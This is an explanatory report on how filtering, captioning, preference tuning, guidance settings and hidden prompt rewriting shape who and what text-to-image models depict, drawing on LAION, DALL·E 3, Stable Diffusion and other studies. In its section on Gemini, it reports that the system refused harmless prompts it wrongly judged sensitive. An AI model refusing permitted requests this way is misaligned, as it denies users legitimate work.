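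Filters can also have opposite effects. OpenAI's filters removed more captions with "woman" than with "man". The CLIP filter kept 61% of texts that mentioned a woman, twice the overall rate, but a smaller share of women's faces than of men's. Taylor and colleagues found that among pictures LAION's predictor scored 6.5 or higher, more captions mentioned women than expected by chance, and fewer mentioned men. A curator who applies several filters in a row can't infer their combined effect from each one's purpose, and has to count what is left.

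### Quality filters for text

Developers of text models also filter the web, and must decide what counts as good writing. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to recognise text that resembled sources it considered high-quality, such as Wikipedia. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan et al., 2022) tested this kind of filter on articles from American high school newspapers. The filter was more likely to rate articles as high quality if they came from larger schools, or from schools in wealthier or urban areas. This is probably because the filter favours text that resembles its examples of good writing, and some students have had more practice writing that way.

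The strictest filter is not always the best one, even by the developer's own measure. Gururangan and colleagues also cite Gao (2021), who found that filtering aggressively with the GPT-3 method made models worse at their tasks.

Other filters have similar effects for different reasons. Hong and colleagues summarise a study by Dodge and colleagues of C4, a large web text dataset whose makers removed pages containing blocklisted words. The filter was more likely to remove mentions of marginalised groups, presumably because words that describe people's identities also appear in pornography and abuse. Lucy and colleagues later ran website creators' descriptions of themselves through many of the language and quality filters that developers use. The share that passed varied with the website's topic and the region its creator came from.

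### Does a dataset only reflect the web?

Schuhmann and colleagues write that LAION-5B "mirrors the broader biases of society in the period of its collection". Developers can use the same idea to defend a model that shows doctors as men, for example, by saying that the web does so too and that nobody at the company chose it.

The mirror comparison misdescribes the dataset. Filtering preserves the make-up of the source only when all groups pass at the same rate, and the studies above found differences by sex, language, sexual orientation, art style and type of school. LAION also discarded nine out of ten images. Schuhmann and colleagues themselves warn that filtering with CLIP may amplify the biases of the web.

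The defence is stronger on where most of a particular skew comes from. Most of the shortfall of women in Hong and colleagues' sample of faces existed before the CLIP filter was applied, with the female share about 9 percentage points below half before filtering and about 12 points below afterwards. OpenAI's unfiltered model also skewed towards men when depicting chief executives. But the filter caused most of the skew towards English, raising its share of the data from about a third to a majority.

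Even an unfiltered pool differs from the web. DataComp's researchers dropped images without alt text and filtered for sexual and toxic content before Hong and colleagues began counting. Fewer than 40% of images on the web have alt text, by Buschek and Thorp's figures, and about 45% of the websites in Common Crawl are mainly in English, though English speakers make up a far smaller share of the world's population.

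Keeping the web's proportions is also a choice when the developer knows about them and can change them. OpenAI weighted its filtered data to restore the proportions of the unfiltered data. It could instead have aimed for equal numbers of male and female chief executives, but it would then have had to decide the right proportions for every other job. No team can do this for every attribute of every picture, so the defence works best for patterns that nobody has counted.

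### A curator outside the developer

LAION did not train Stable Diffusion or sell access to it. It presented its list of links and texts as an index for research and recommended "academic use-only". Schuhmann and colleagues wrote that nobody should use the dataset as it stood to put a model into production.

But this advice was not binding. LAION released its list under a licence that allows commercial use, and it took money and computing power from Stability AI, which later offered a product. Schuhmann reports that LAION itself provided the aesthetic subset to the Stable Diffusion team. LAION therefore knew of at least one group using its data to build an image generator for the public.

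In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found that LAION-5B linked to more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse. LAION took the dataset offline and, in August 2024, released Re-LAION-5B, a version without the links to known abuse material. Neither step could change the models developers had already trained or the images they had already downloaded.

The Stanford researchers could find these images because LAION had published its list. Most of the other studies described here also depended on public data. A developer that keeps its dataset private avoids this kind of scrutiny.

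### What developers disclose now

LAION-5B and its aesthetic score now seem mainly of historical interest for the leading image models, though nobody outside the companies can show whether they are still used. In 2022, Stability AI named the LAION datasets it used. In its 2024 model card for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, it described the training data only as "a wide variety of data, including synthetic data and filtered publicly available data". Taylor and colleagues suggest that criticism and lawsuits have made developers more careful about what they reveal.

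OpenAI has also become less specific. In 2022 it published the share of images that its filters removed and the filters' effect on the words "woman" and "man". Its card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 lists only broad categories of sources, so an outsider can't tell which pictures the company removed, where it set its cut-offs, whose taste defined a good picture, or whether it measured the side effects.

The aesthetic predictor has outlasted the dataset. Taylor and colleagues found that companies have used it to select images for their internal datasets, and researchers use it to score the output of new models. If a team uses the predictor to pick training images and then to test the resulting model, the same few hundred AI enthusiasts and the same photography contests influence both the model and its score.

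*Nucleus-Image* gives the most detailed account of a recent pipeline. The Nucleus AI team sorted its pictures into five quality tiers and used the tiers to decide how often each picture would appear in training. A picture with a low score therefore appears less often but is not always removed. In describing the scoring step, the team does not identify the people whose ratings calibrated it.

Unlike LAION, the team also kept pictures whose alt text scored as a poor match for the image, and had a model write new captions for them. This should reduce the losses Hong and colleagues measured for groups whose pictures tend to have poor alt text, but it also means a captioning model now describes those people.

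## Captions: how words get their pictures

An image model learns what to draw for a word from the pictures whose captions contain it. If a dataset holds thousands of pictures of doctors in green scrubs and no caption mentions scrubs, the model will still learn to draw some doctors in green scrubs. But a user who types "green scrubs" may not get them, because nothing in training tied those words to those pictures.

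In *Pristine Models*, Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested how much it matters when captions leave out the subject's name. They trained image models on ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. One model learned from captions that named the main subject of every picture. For a second model, the captions named the subject in only 131 classes, nearly all of dogs and similar animals. In the other 869 classes, they called it "the object" but still described its colour, parts and surroundings. When the researchers asked for things from those 869 classes by name, a classifier recognised them in 56% of the first model's pictures and 3% of the second's. When the researchers described a thing without naming it, such as "a small red beetle with black spots" for a ladybird, the rates were 40% and 30%. The second model had learned to draw many of these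 things, but rarely produced them when asked for them by name.

Curators can also add words to captions so that users can ask for particular features. *Steering Generative Models for Accessibility* (2026) describes a model that draws simple pictures to accompany easy-to-read texts. The paper reports that the model's makers added the background colour, skin colour and hair colour to every training caption. They took the skin colours from an existing customisation tool, which offered "White", "Black", "Asian", "Mulatto" and "Aztec", and they acknowledge that these categories don't meet current standards. The captions therefore determined which features users could control and which words would work.

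### When captions name only the exception

Suppose a dataset contains 100 photographs of doctors, 70 of men and 30 of women. The caption writers thought a doctor's sex was more worth mentioning when the doctor was a woman, so they mentioned it for 20 of the 30 women and 7 of the 70 men. The other 73 captions, for 63 men and 10 women, say only "doctor". A model that copied this pattern exactly would produce a man for the prompt "doctor" 86% of the time (63/73), although men appear in only 70% of the photographs.

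In general, let π be the share of men in the pictures, and let m and w be the fractions of men's and women's captions that name the sex. Among the captions that don't, the odds of a man are

π/(1 − π) × (1 − m)/(1 − w)

The first factor, 70/30, comes from the pictures. The second factor, 0.9 ÷ 1/3 = 2.7, comes entirely from the caption writers, and would be 1 if they mentioned sex equally often for men and women.

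| Captions that name the sex | Pictures captioned only "doctor" | Share of men among them | Captions that say "woman doctor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 men, 30 women | 70% | 0 |
| 7 of the men, 20 of the women | 63 men, 10 women | 86% | 20 |
| Half of each | 35 men, 15 women | 70% | 15 |
| 55 of the men, 15 of the women | 15 men, 15 women | 50% | 15 |

Every row uses the same pictures, so a curator could shift what the model draws for "doctor" from 86% men to an even split by changing only the captions. A real model would match these figures only roughly, because what it learns from "woman doctor" also affects what it draws for "doctor".

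### Whom describers mark

Real captions show the same pattern. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, examined LAION captions that mention one of 62 occupations. On average, 59.5% of them stated the person's sex. For mechanics, captions stated it for 68% of the women but only 30% of the men. By the formula above, this difference alone multiplies the odds of a man among captions that don't state sex by 0.70/0.32, or about 2.2.

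Caption writers also mention race unevenly. Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, studied COCO, a widely used set of photographs with human-written captions. The caption writers mentioned race for 0.54% of people who appeared Black and 0.03% of people who appeared white. In about a quarter of the cases where they called someone white, the caption also mentioned a person of another race.

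The unevenness hardly changes who appears when a prompt doesn't mention race, since more than 99% of the captions for both groups don't mention it either. It matters more for users who ask for a particular race. Among 100,000 people who appear white, only about 30 would have a caption that says so.

*Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017) found the same habit in Dutch and German. Describers often noted when someone wasn't white, but generally called someone white only to contrast them with another person in the picture.

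Captioning models do this too, although the older ones mostly left race out. Zhao and colleagues found no racial terms in the output of five of the six models they tested. *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared what newer models wrote about similar pictures of Black and white people. The models frequently described Black people as "Black" or "African-American" but did not describe white people as "white" or "Caucasian". One model also invented backgrounds for people pictured running. It wrote that a Black man grew up in a low-income neighbourhood and that a white woman's parents were successful businesspeople.

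A captioning rule can prevent uneven mention of gender. The expert describers who wrote captions for *Winoground* (2022), a test of how well models connect words and pictures, used "person" in place of "woman" or "man". In a training set, that rule would correspond to the first row of the table. The plain word "doctor" would keep the proportions of the pictures, but the model would not learn from the captions what "woman doctor" means.

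### The mismatch between captions and prompts

Several studies had found that image models' outputs were more skewed than their training data, a pattern researchers call bias amplification. Seshadri and colleagues suspected that part of this came from differences between test prompts and training captions. People who test a model for bias type "a photo of the face of a mechanic", whereas a training caption might describe a smiling young female mechanic inspecting a car part in a repair shop.

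They generated 500 pictures for each of the 62 occupations with each of four prompts, using Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. They compared these with up to 500 training pictures per occupation. If G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training pictures, amplification is

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

For example, women made up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and 10% of those the model generated, so A = 40 − 25 = 15 percentage points. But women also made up 10% of the engineers in training pictures whose captions didn't state the engineer's sex, so the model didn't amplify the imbalance in those pictures.

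For Stable Diffusion 1.4, the average over all occupations and prompts fell as the researchers chose training captions that looked more like the prompts:

| Training captions in the comparison | Average amplification, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Any that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only those that don't state the sex | 8.66 |
| Those most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Those most similar to the prompt that don't state the sex | 4.35 |

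About two thirds of the apparent amplification therefore came from the mismatch. When the researchers used the training captions as prompts, amplification fell to 0.68 points. That figure understates amplification because many of those captions state the person's sex, and the images nearly always matched. For captions that didn't state it, amplification was 2.05 points.

Some amplification remains unexplained, and it depends on the wording of the prompt. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "a photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women. The calculation left out occupations where the model leaned the opposite way from its training data.

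None of this helps a user who types "mechanic" and still gets a higher share of men than the training pictures contain, but a curator could change that result. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting captions to resemble real prompts, which doesn't require redesigning the model.

Captions also go a long way towards predicting whether a model's pictures for a word will show mostly men or mostly women. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to label the apparent sex of nearly 200 million people in LAION-400M, an earlier and smaller dataset than LAION-5B. For more than 2,000 words for people, such as "sailor" and "client", they calculated the share of women in pictures whose alt text contained the word. They then generated 100 pictures for each word with two early versions of Stable Diffusion. A straight-line fit from the shares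 in the dataset explained about 64% of the variation between words in the models' output. This doesn't mean that 64% of any single word's lean towards men or women came from the data. Both models had trained on parts of LAION-5B, which the researchers expected to be similar to LAION-400M.

Alt text describes a whole picture, so a model may link a word to anyone in it. Girrbach and colleagues found that people they labelled as Middle Eastern were about three times as common in pictures with crime-related alt text as in the dataset overall, and people they labelled as Black were about one and a half times as common. A caption about a crime might accompany a picture of a suspect, a victim or a police officer, and training gives the model no direct way to distinguish them.

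### Three sources of captions

Alt text often barely describes the picture. Betker, Goh and colleagues, in *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, give the example of a picture of a white bathtub whose alt text was an advertisement for a plumbing retailer's website. They say such captions usually leave out background objects such as the sink in a kitchen, the number and position of things, their colours and sizes, and any writing in the picture.

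Captions people write for a dataset are more accurate but expensive and short. *From Descriptive Richness to Bias* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2024) compared COCO's human captions with machine captions of the same photographs. The human captions averaged 11 tokens and named 43% of the objects. Captions from ShareGPT4V, a collection made with OpenAI's GPT-4 Vision, averaged 166 tokens and named 62%.

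The longer captions contained more errors. About 21% of the ShareGPT4V captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the image, and 2.5% gave the wrong sex. The human captions scored zero on these measures, but they also served as a standard for judging the machine captions. When Hirota and colleagues trained captioning models on the machine captions, these problems usually got worse.

One of their results resembles the doctor example. People describing pictures mentioned handbags about equally often for men and women, while the ShareGPT4V captions mentioned them much more often for men. An image model trained on such captions would be given many pictures of women with handbags captioned only "woman", and could learn to draw handbags nobody asked for.

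Machine captions also leave out information that isn't visible in the image. *CapsFusion* (2023) describes them as well formed but often lacking real-world detail that the original web text can supply. A captioning model may produce "a woman at a lectern" for a photo whose web page named the speaker and the conference.

### How OpenAI recaptioned its data for DALL·E 3

In 2023, Betker and colleagues at OpenAI replaced most of their web captions with machine captions, a method known as recaptioning. They started with a language model that could also take in a picture i, in the form of a list of numbers F(i) from CLIP. Training raised the probability of each piece of caption text t_j, given the pieces before it and the picture, by maximising

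Σ_j log P(t_j | t_{j−k}, …, t_{j−1}, F(i))

The resulting captioner still tended to leave out details. The team therefore trained one version further on a small set of short captions that described only the main subject, and another on a small set of long captions that covered the surroundings, background, colours, style and any text in the picture. It then ran both versions on every image in the dataset, so the people who put together those two small sets decided what millions of captions would mention.

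To test the effect, the team trained three image models of the same design on the same pictures. One used only the original captions, another used 95% short machine captions, and the third used 95% long machine captions. Measured by CLIP score, images from the two models trained with machine captions matched the original captions slightly better and long descriptions much better. The team also compared mixtures with 65%, 80%, 90% and 95% long machine captions. Higher shares did better, and the team dropped the 65% mixture midway because it was so far behind.

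DALL·E 3 was trained on 95% machine captions and 5% original ones. The team kept some human text because an image model can learn to depend on its captioner's habits, such as starting every caption with "a". On DrawBench, a set of difficult test prompts, an AI judge accepted 70.4% of DALL·E 3's pictures, compared with 49.0% for DALL·E 2 and 46.9% for Stable Diffusion XL. With longer versions of the prompts, the figures were 81.0%, 52.4% and 51.1%. Betker and colleagues caution that DALL·E 3 had many other improvements, so these gains don't measure the effect of captions alone.

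The captioner's weaknesses also carried over to DALL·E 3. The captioner was unreliable about where objects were, and DALL·E 3 was unreliable with phrases such as "to the left of". The captioner also invented or left out the species of plants and birds, and DALL·E 3 did poorly when asked for particular species.

Training on long captions created a new mismatch, since many users type only a few words. One remedy is to train on both short and long captions. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (2023) found that short captions brought training closer to real prompts, long ones helped the model learn more from each picture, and a mixture improved results in every respect. OpenAI chose instead to have GPT-4 expand users' prompts.

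### Instructions as a list of choices

Teams now usually give a ready-made captioning model a written instruction. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *i1*, captioned 168 million images by giving a Qwen model one instruction: "Describe the image in detail using one paragraph." They found that the choice of captioner had an important effect on the finished image model and that training on long captions still made models weaker on short prompts.

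That sentence is itself a prompt, and it leaves as much open as "a photo of a doctor at work". It doesn't specify whether the captioner should mention a doctor's sex, so the people who trained the captioner have in effect decided how often it does. Recaptioning moves the choice from millions of web authors to one team. Whatever that team specifies is an inscription, but the rest depends on another developer's model.

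The Nucleus AI team kept part of the web authors' contribution. As *Nucleus-Image* explains, the team scored how well each picture matched its web text and applied three rules:

- Above 0.65, it kept the web text as a caption.
- From 0.30 to 0.65, a captioning model wrote an improved version from the picture and the web text together, so that names and other specific details could survive.
- Below 0.30, a captioning model wrote a new caption without relying on the web text's description.

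The team set these thresholds by checking them against human-labelled examples. Almost no pairs score even 0.5 on the scale LAION used, so the team must either have scored pairs differently or kept very little web text unchanged. It also sent diagrams and pictures containing text to more precise captioning models, because errors were more likely in those images.

Sundara Rajan and colleagues printed the full instructions they gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for their ImageNet captions, which makes the choices unusually easy to see.

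| Instruction | Effect on the captions |
|---|---|
| Write about 40 words | Details compete for space |
| Name the main subject from its ImageNet class | The most important noun comes from a fixed list |
| Describe light, shadow, camera height and framing | Users can ask for these as a photographer would |
| Mention materials, and weight, wetness or motion where evident | Physical details take up some of the 40 words |
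| Describe only what is clearly visible | Most names, places and dates disappear |

Gemini wasn't instructed to mention anyone's sex, age or race. One ImageNet class is "lab coat", so for a picture of a doctor in that class, the main subject would be the coat. Whether the caption mentions that a woman is wearing it depends on Gemini. These choices suited a study of whether a model could learn lighting and materials from pictures of things it shouldn't draw, but they would suit a general image generator less well. For a larger experiment on web images, the researchers used ready-made captions from another model, LLaVA-NeXT, and so adopted other people's choices.

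*MONET* (2026), an open dataset for training image models, comes with an audit instruction that tells a model to record the number of people in a picture, their predominant sex and age, their average skin tone on a six-point scale, and their body types. The model is told to answer "unknown" where the picture doesn't show enough. Curators can use these labels to count who appears in the dataset, but the labels help users ask for these features only if the captions include them too.

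Including descriptors such as race in captions for everyone would end the uneven mention, but it would require judging each person from appearance alone. People often disagree about such judgements. When two annotators labelled race for Girrbach and colleagues, their agreement was 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

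## Default settings and hidden instructions

Training on captioned pictures gives a model its initial p(a|c), the probability of each way of filling the gaps in a prompt. Developers then change that distribution before anyone sees a picture. They tune the model towards outputs that people like, set how strongly each generation step steers the picture towards the prompt, use a language model to reword requests, and block some results.

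### Tuning on people's preferences

Once people have compared pairs of outputs, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each picture a score, r. In the standard formula, the probability that a rater picks picture x₁ over picture x₂ is

1 / (1 + e^(r(x₂) − r(x₁)))

The developer then trains the image model to produce pictures with higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is

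p_tuned(x|c) ∝ p(x|c) e^(r(x,c)/β)

A mild preference among raters can make a model's output nearly uniform. Suppose half of a model's pictures of doctors have soft golden light, and raters prefer the golden picture 73% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 1. With β = 1/3, tuning multiplies the odds of golden light by e³, or about 20, so 95% of the pictures then have it. The developer chooses β, and so decides how strongly the raters' taste shapes the output.

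Reward models differ in whose ratings they learn from. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues, 2026) reports that PickScore learned from a dataset of more than half a million choices by users of an image generator, and ImageReward from 137,000 comparisons by experts.

The choice of reward model affects how the pictures look. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) tested this with models that fill in a missing part of an image. One reward model, PickScore, gave higher scores to dim lighting, simple compositions and muted colours. When the researchers tuned BrushNet with another, HPSv2, its pictures became too bright, too detailed and unnaturally vivid, and no longer seemed to match what people like. HPSv2 suited FLUX.1 Fill, whose pictures are plain before tuning. Combining several reward models gave more balanced results.

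Commercial products have recognisable house styles too. *For a Semiotic Approach to Generative Image AI* (D'Armenio, Dondero and colleagues, 2025) compared the image generators Midjourney and DALL·E 3. Midjourney's pictures tended to imitate familiar kinds of art, down to brush marks and canvas, while DALL·E's looked plainer and almost like teaching material. Midjourney does not publish its methods, so outsiders can't tell how much of its style comes from tuning and how much from its choice of training pictures.

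### Whose preferences tuning passes on

Comparing a text model's answers with opinion polls makes it easier to see whose views the model reflects. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues gave nine models nearly 1,500 multiple-choice questions from American surveys. For each question, they compared the probabilities a model assigned to the possible answers with how 60 groups of Americans had responded. The untuned models came closest to people with lower incomes and moderate views, while the models that OpenAI had tuned on human feedback came closer to liberal, well-educated people with higher incomes.

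Tuning also narrowed the range of answers. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99% when Americans were divided about him. That model is now four years old, and its multiple-choice answers may not predict what it would have written in an essay. But the result resembles the golden light in the example above, because the model gave one group's majority view as almost its only answer.

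Newer studies look for similar effects in image reward models. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that PickScore and three other models trained on human preferences gave higher scores to more attractive faces, even though the caption was only "a photo of a face". The researchers used CLIP, the starting point for several of these models, as a control, and they attribute the bias to the preference training. ImageReward showed less of it, perhaps because its instructions to raters put the least emphasis on personal or aesthetic preference. If so, those instructions affected what kind of face a tuned model tends to draw. The researchers caution that some of their edits to the faces may simply have come out better than others.

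*Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) tested ReNO, a method that adjusts an image model's starting noise to raise a picture's score. With ImageReward and another reward model, HPS, pictures of varied people converged on White people. PickScore caused the largest increase in sexualised content and bare skin. ReNO doesn't change the image model's weights, so tuning might produce effects of a different size, but tuning rewards the same features. ImageReward did comparatively well on attractiveness and badly on race, so a developer can't choose a reward model based on one test.

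*From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) compared three preference-trained models with CLIP, the model all three started from, to separate the raters' influence from that of the underlying model. The test pictures showed people of different sexes and ethnicities doing the same things, such as baking. The makers of one of the three, HPSv2.1, have not released the ratings it was trained on. Outsiders can measure which pictures it scores highly, but they can't look up whose ratings shaped those scores.

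### The guidance scale

At each step of generation, Stable Diffusion estimates the noise in the picture twice, once with the user's prompt c and once with an empty prompt, ∅. It can work with an empty prompt because the training program sometimes left the caption out. The program then combines the two estimates:

ε_w = ε(x,∅) + w[ε(x,c) − ε(x,∅)]

Here x is the noisy picture and w is the guidance scale. At w = 0 the prompt has no effect, and at w = 1 the program uses the ordinary estimate. Above 1, it exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans introduced this method in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). The software released with the first Stable Diffusion set w to 7.5 unless the user changed it.

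Ideally, the resulting pictures follow a distribution proportional to

p(x) p(c|x)^w

where p(x) is the probability of a picture without any prompt, and p(c|x) is the probability of the prompt given the picture. Suppose men and women appear equally often in a model's unprompted pictures, and the prompt "doctor" gives 60% men and 40% women at w = 1. The prompt is then 1.5 times as probable for a picture of a man as for one of a woman. Guidance raises that ratio to the power w. Since 1.5^7.5 ≈ 21, the model would show 21 men for every woman, or about 95% men.

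Guidance exaggerates the difference between the prompted and unprompted pictures, so it does not always favour the majority. The last column of the table shows the same prompt, "doctor", in a model whose unprompted pictures contain 70% men. The prompt produces a smaller share of men than that, so guidance increases the share of women.

| Guidance scale w | Share of men for "doctor" if unprompted pictures have 50% men | Share of men for "doctor" if unprompted pictures have 70% men |
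|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 69% | 49% |
| 4 | 84% | 28% |
| 7.5 | 95% | 8% |

In this model, men would be the majority without a prompt or with a prompt whose effect isn't exaggerated, but nearly all the doctors would be women at the default setting.

Real programs only approximate these figures. The calculation assumes that every picture of a man fits the prompt equally well, but a man in a white coat fits "doctor" better than a man on a beach, and guidance favours the best-fitting pictures of either sex. The program also applies the formula to half-finished pictures that still contain noise. Combining two estimates for noisy pictures gives a different result from adding noise to the ideal distribution and estimating from that, so even a perfect network's output would differ somewhat from the ideal. Real networks also make errors, which a high w magnifies.

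Developers use guidance because pictures made at w = 1 often look vague and follow the prompt poorly. Raising w makes them sharper and closer to the request, but less varied. Developers who know about this loss of variety accept it as a side effect. Guidance may also explain part of the bias amplification that remained after Seshadri and colleagues matched training captions to prompts.

People who run Stable Diffusion themselves can change the guidance weight, w. Many hosted products don't offer this setting, and some may use no guidance at all. OpenAI's *Image generation* lists quality, size, format and compression as the settings programmers can adjust.

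### How DALL·E 3 reworded prompts

When OpenAI released DALL·E 3 inside ChatGPT in October 2023, GPT-4 wrote the prompts that the image model received. If a user's request was vague, GPT-4 added details to make the picture more interesting. OpenAI also used this step to apply its rules by removing the names of public figures and describing branded objects in generic terms.

In an early trial, the people in DALL·E 3's pictures tended to be white, young and female. OpenAI responded by changing ChatGPT's instructions so that it would specify more varied people when the user had not said who to show. DALL·E 3's system card calls adding such details "grounding". If a user asked for "a portrait of a veterinarian", for example, ChatGPT would write several more detailed scenes with different people. The image model's weights did not change, so it kept its tendency towards young white women.

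Early versions of the rewording sometimes added people to scenes that had none, or gave human characteristics to things that weren't human. OpenAI acknowledged that rewording can change what a prompt means, carry its own biases and go against a user's preferences.

OpenAI also compared several ways of rewording prompts, scoring each by how closely the results matched the behaviour it wanted. The original instructions scored 60.8 and the revised ones 64.0, though the scores are meaningful only relative to one another. Adding a second round of rewording by a specially trained GPT-3.5 raised the score to 77.1. OpenAI launched with the 64.0 version because of trade-offs involving speed, performance and user experience, so these considerations partly determined who appeared in DALL·E 3's pictures.

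### Instructions inside the image model

Some newer image models have a built-in language model that reads the prompt together with a fixed instruction, called a system prompt, which users may never see. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) compared four such models, including Qwen-Image, with four that use older ways of reading text. Each model generated ten pictures for each of 1,024 prompts, which ranged from simple ones such as "A botanist" to long descriptions. Another AI model judged the sex, age, ethnicity and appearance of the people shown, leaving out any attribute the prompt had specified.

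The four models with built-in language models followed prompts more closely, but their pictures of people were also more skewed. This comparison doesn't show that the language models were responsible, because the eight image models differ in many other ways, such as their training data. Park and colleagues therefore removed the system prompts and found that the language models' internal representations of the same requests had weaker associations with gender. Text decoded from these representations also contained fewer gendered words. With the system prompts in place, the demographic details in the decoded text matched those in the pictures 64% of the time, so a good deal of what appeared in the pictures came from somewhere else.

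Specifying one attribute also affected others. A request for "a female civil engineer" often produced a white woman with blonde hair. OpenAI gives a similar example for DALL·E 3, a concert scene with a female violinist and a male guitarist. Describing the guitarist as Asian made the violinist more likely to look Asian too, but describing him as African had no such effect on her.

Park and colleagues' remedy, FairPro, has the language model write a new system prompt for each request. The model first looks for stereotyped ways it might fill in details the user left open, then writes an instruction to vary those details and keep what the user specified. On a standard test of how well pictures match prompts, Qwen-Image's score barely changed, from 0.877 to 0.874. FairPro added about 5% to the computation needed for generation.

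### Gemini's pictures of people

Google added image generation to its Gemini app in early February 2024, using its Imagen 2 model. Within three weeks, people were angry about pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and about Gemini's apparent refusal to show white people, as Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) reported. Google paused generating images of people on 22 February, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

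The next day, in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), the Google executive Prabhakar Raghavan explained what had happened. He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to avoid violent or sexually explicit images and depictions of real people. Google also wanted the feature to work for users worldwide. Someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity, so Google tuned Gemini to show a range of people. But someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get an accurate picture.

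Raghavan writes that the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and that over time Gemini became much more cautious than Google had intended, refusing harmless prompts that it wrongly classified as sensitive. The word "tuning", which Raghavan uses throughout, could mean a change to the model's weights, an instruction to add words to prompts, or both.

In either case, Google had made the mix of people depend too little on the prompt. Pictures of Vikings in the training data probably gave the model a fair idea of what Vikings looked like, but a correction meant for prompts about dog walkers overrode it. *Back to the Communities* (Kiden, Peter and colleagues, 2025) cites the Nazi soldiers as an example of how attempts to reduce bias can cause new harm when developers ignore context.

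This fault was visible in a single picture, unlike a skew towards male doctors, which appears only across many pictures. Public controversies therefore give a distorted view of hidden corrections, because people don't complain about a picture of a dog walker whose ethnicity seems unremarkable.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in a note that the responses were "completely unacceptable" and promised structural changes, new product guidelines, better launch processes and more testing (Michigan Public, 2024). Google brought back pictures of people in August 2024, with a newer model and at first only for paying customers.

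### What products disclose about rewording

Developers now document some of their prompt rewriting, but mostly for programmers.

| Product | Does it reword prompts? | Who can see the new wording? | Can it be switched off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | Yes | Users can obtain it along with the picture | Users have little or no control |
| OpenAI's image tool for programmers (2026) | Yes, automatically | The programmer, in a field of the response | The tool's list of options includes no switch |
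| Imagen 3 and 4 on Google Cloud | Yes, by default | The programmer, if the original prompt has fewer than 30 words | Yes |
| Midjourney | The company had not explained this by April 2025 | Nobody outside the company | Unknown |

The information on DALL·E 3 and Midjourney comes from D'Armenio and colleagues. They point out that, because of the rewording, outsiders can study DALL·E 3 only as a whole system, not the image model alone.

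Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* shows how much a rewriter can add. The example prompt asks for a raccoon in formal clothes and a top hat, painted in the style of Van Gogh. One rewritten version adds a crisp white shirt, a bow tie, a background of blue, yellow and green, and a dramatic shadow, and describes the raccoon as "whimsical and sophisticated". Google warns that switching the rewriter off may make pictures worse and less like the prompt, but for one fast version of Imagen 4 it advises doing so if complex prompts give poor results.

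A programmer who builds an app on either company's system can see the rewritten text, but the app's users see it only if the programmer shows it to them. Because of its 30-word limit, Google also withholds the rewritten text from people who write long prompts. These people have specified the most and would presumably want to check whether the rewriter changed any of it.

### Filters on finished pictures

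DALL·E 3 had several layers of filters. ChatGPT could refuse a request, one classifier checked the prompt, blocklists caught particular words, and another classifier checked the finished picture. OpenAI added some of these after an early trial in which the model occasionally drew public figures whom users had not named.

The classifier for sexually suggestive pictures depended on several people's judgement of what counts as suggestive. OpenAI first labelled its training images by whether their prompts were unsafe, but unsafe prompts often produced harmless pictures, so it used a Microsoft image-scoring service to correct the labels. It also checked 1,024 images by hand to set the cut-off. In OpenAI's tests, the final classifier caught 94% of the suggestive pictures from the early trial and wrongly flagged about 10% of the harmless pictures in another test set.

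Innocent prompts, such as OpenAI's example of a person enjoying a picnic in a park, sometimes produced suggestive pictures, especially of women. When the classifier flagged such a picture, the system could send the prompt back to the image model with a hidden marker instead of refusing the request. The marker made the classifier steer the next attempt away from similar content. With this method, prompts designed to cause the problem produced suggestive pictures only 0.7% of the time.

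According to its 2026 documentation, OpenAI lets programmers choose between standard filtering, the default, and a less restrictive setting. If the system blocks a picture, it can report whether the problem lay in the request or the output, and a broad category such as violence, but not the classifier's scores. OpenAI advises most programmers to keep the message to their users generic, so a person whose harmless picture was blocked may learn only that the request failed.

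### Midjourney's default images

An image model produces a picture even if the words in the prompt were not in its training data. Simonen and colleagues noticed that Midjourney often produced very similar pictures for unrelated, unfamiliar prompts, and called these "default images".

They started with 130 prompts that a user might type but that were probably rare in training data, including invented names, misspelled words, web addresses, abbreviations, and words in Finnish and Tagalog. To check for rarity, they looked the prompts up in a search engine covering 5.8 billion pairs of images and captions. They then generated four pictures for each prompt with Midjourney 6.1 and sorted all 520 by eye.

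This produced ten recurring images. One, named "Lady-Birdhead", shows a woman with a bird where a hat would be. The Tagalog words *bata* (child), *aso* (dog) and *apoy* (fire) produced overlapping groups of these images. Adding "in the style of cubism" to such a prompt changed the style but kept the subject. Adding familiar words usually made the default image disappear.

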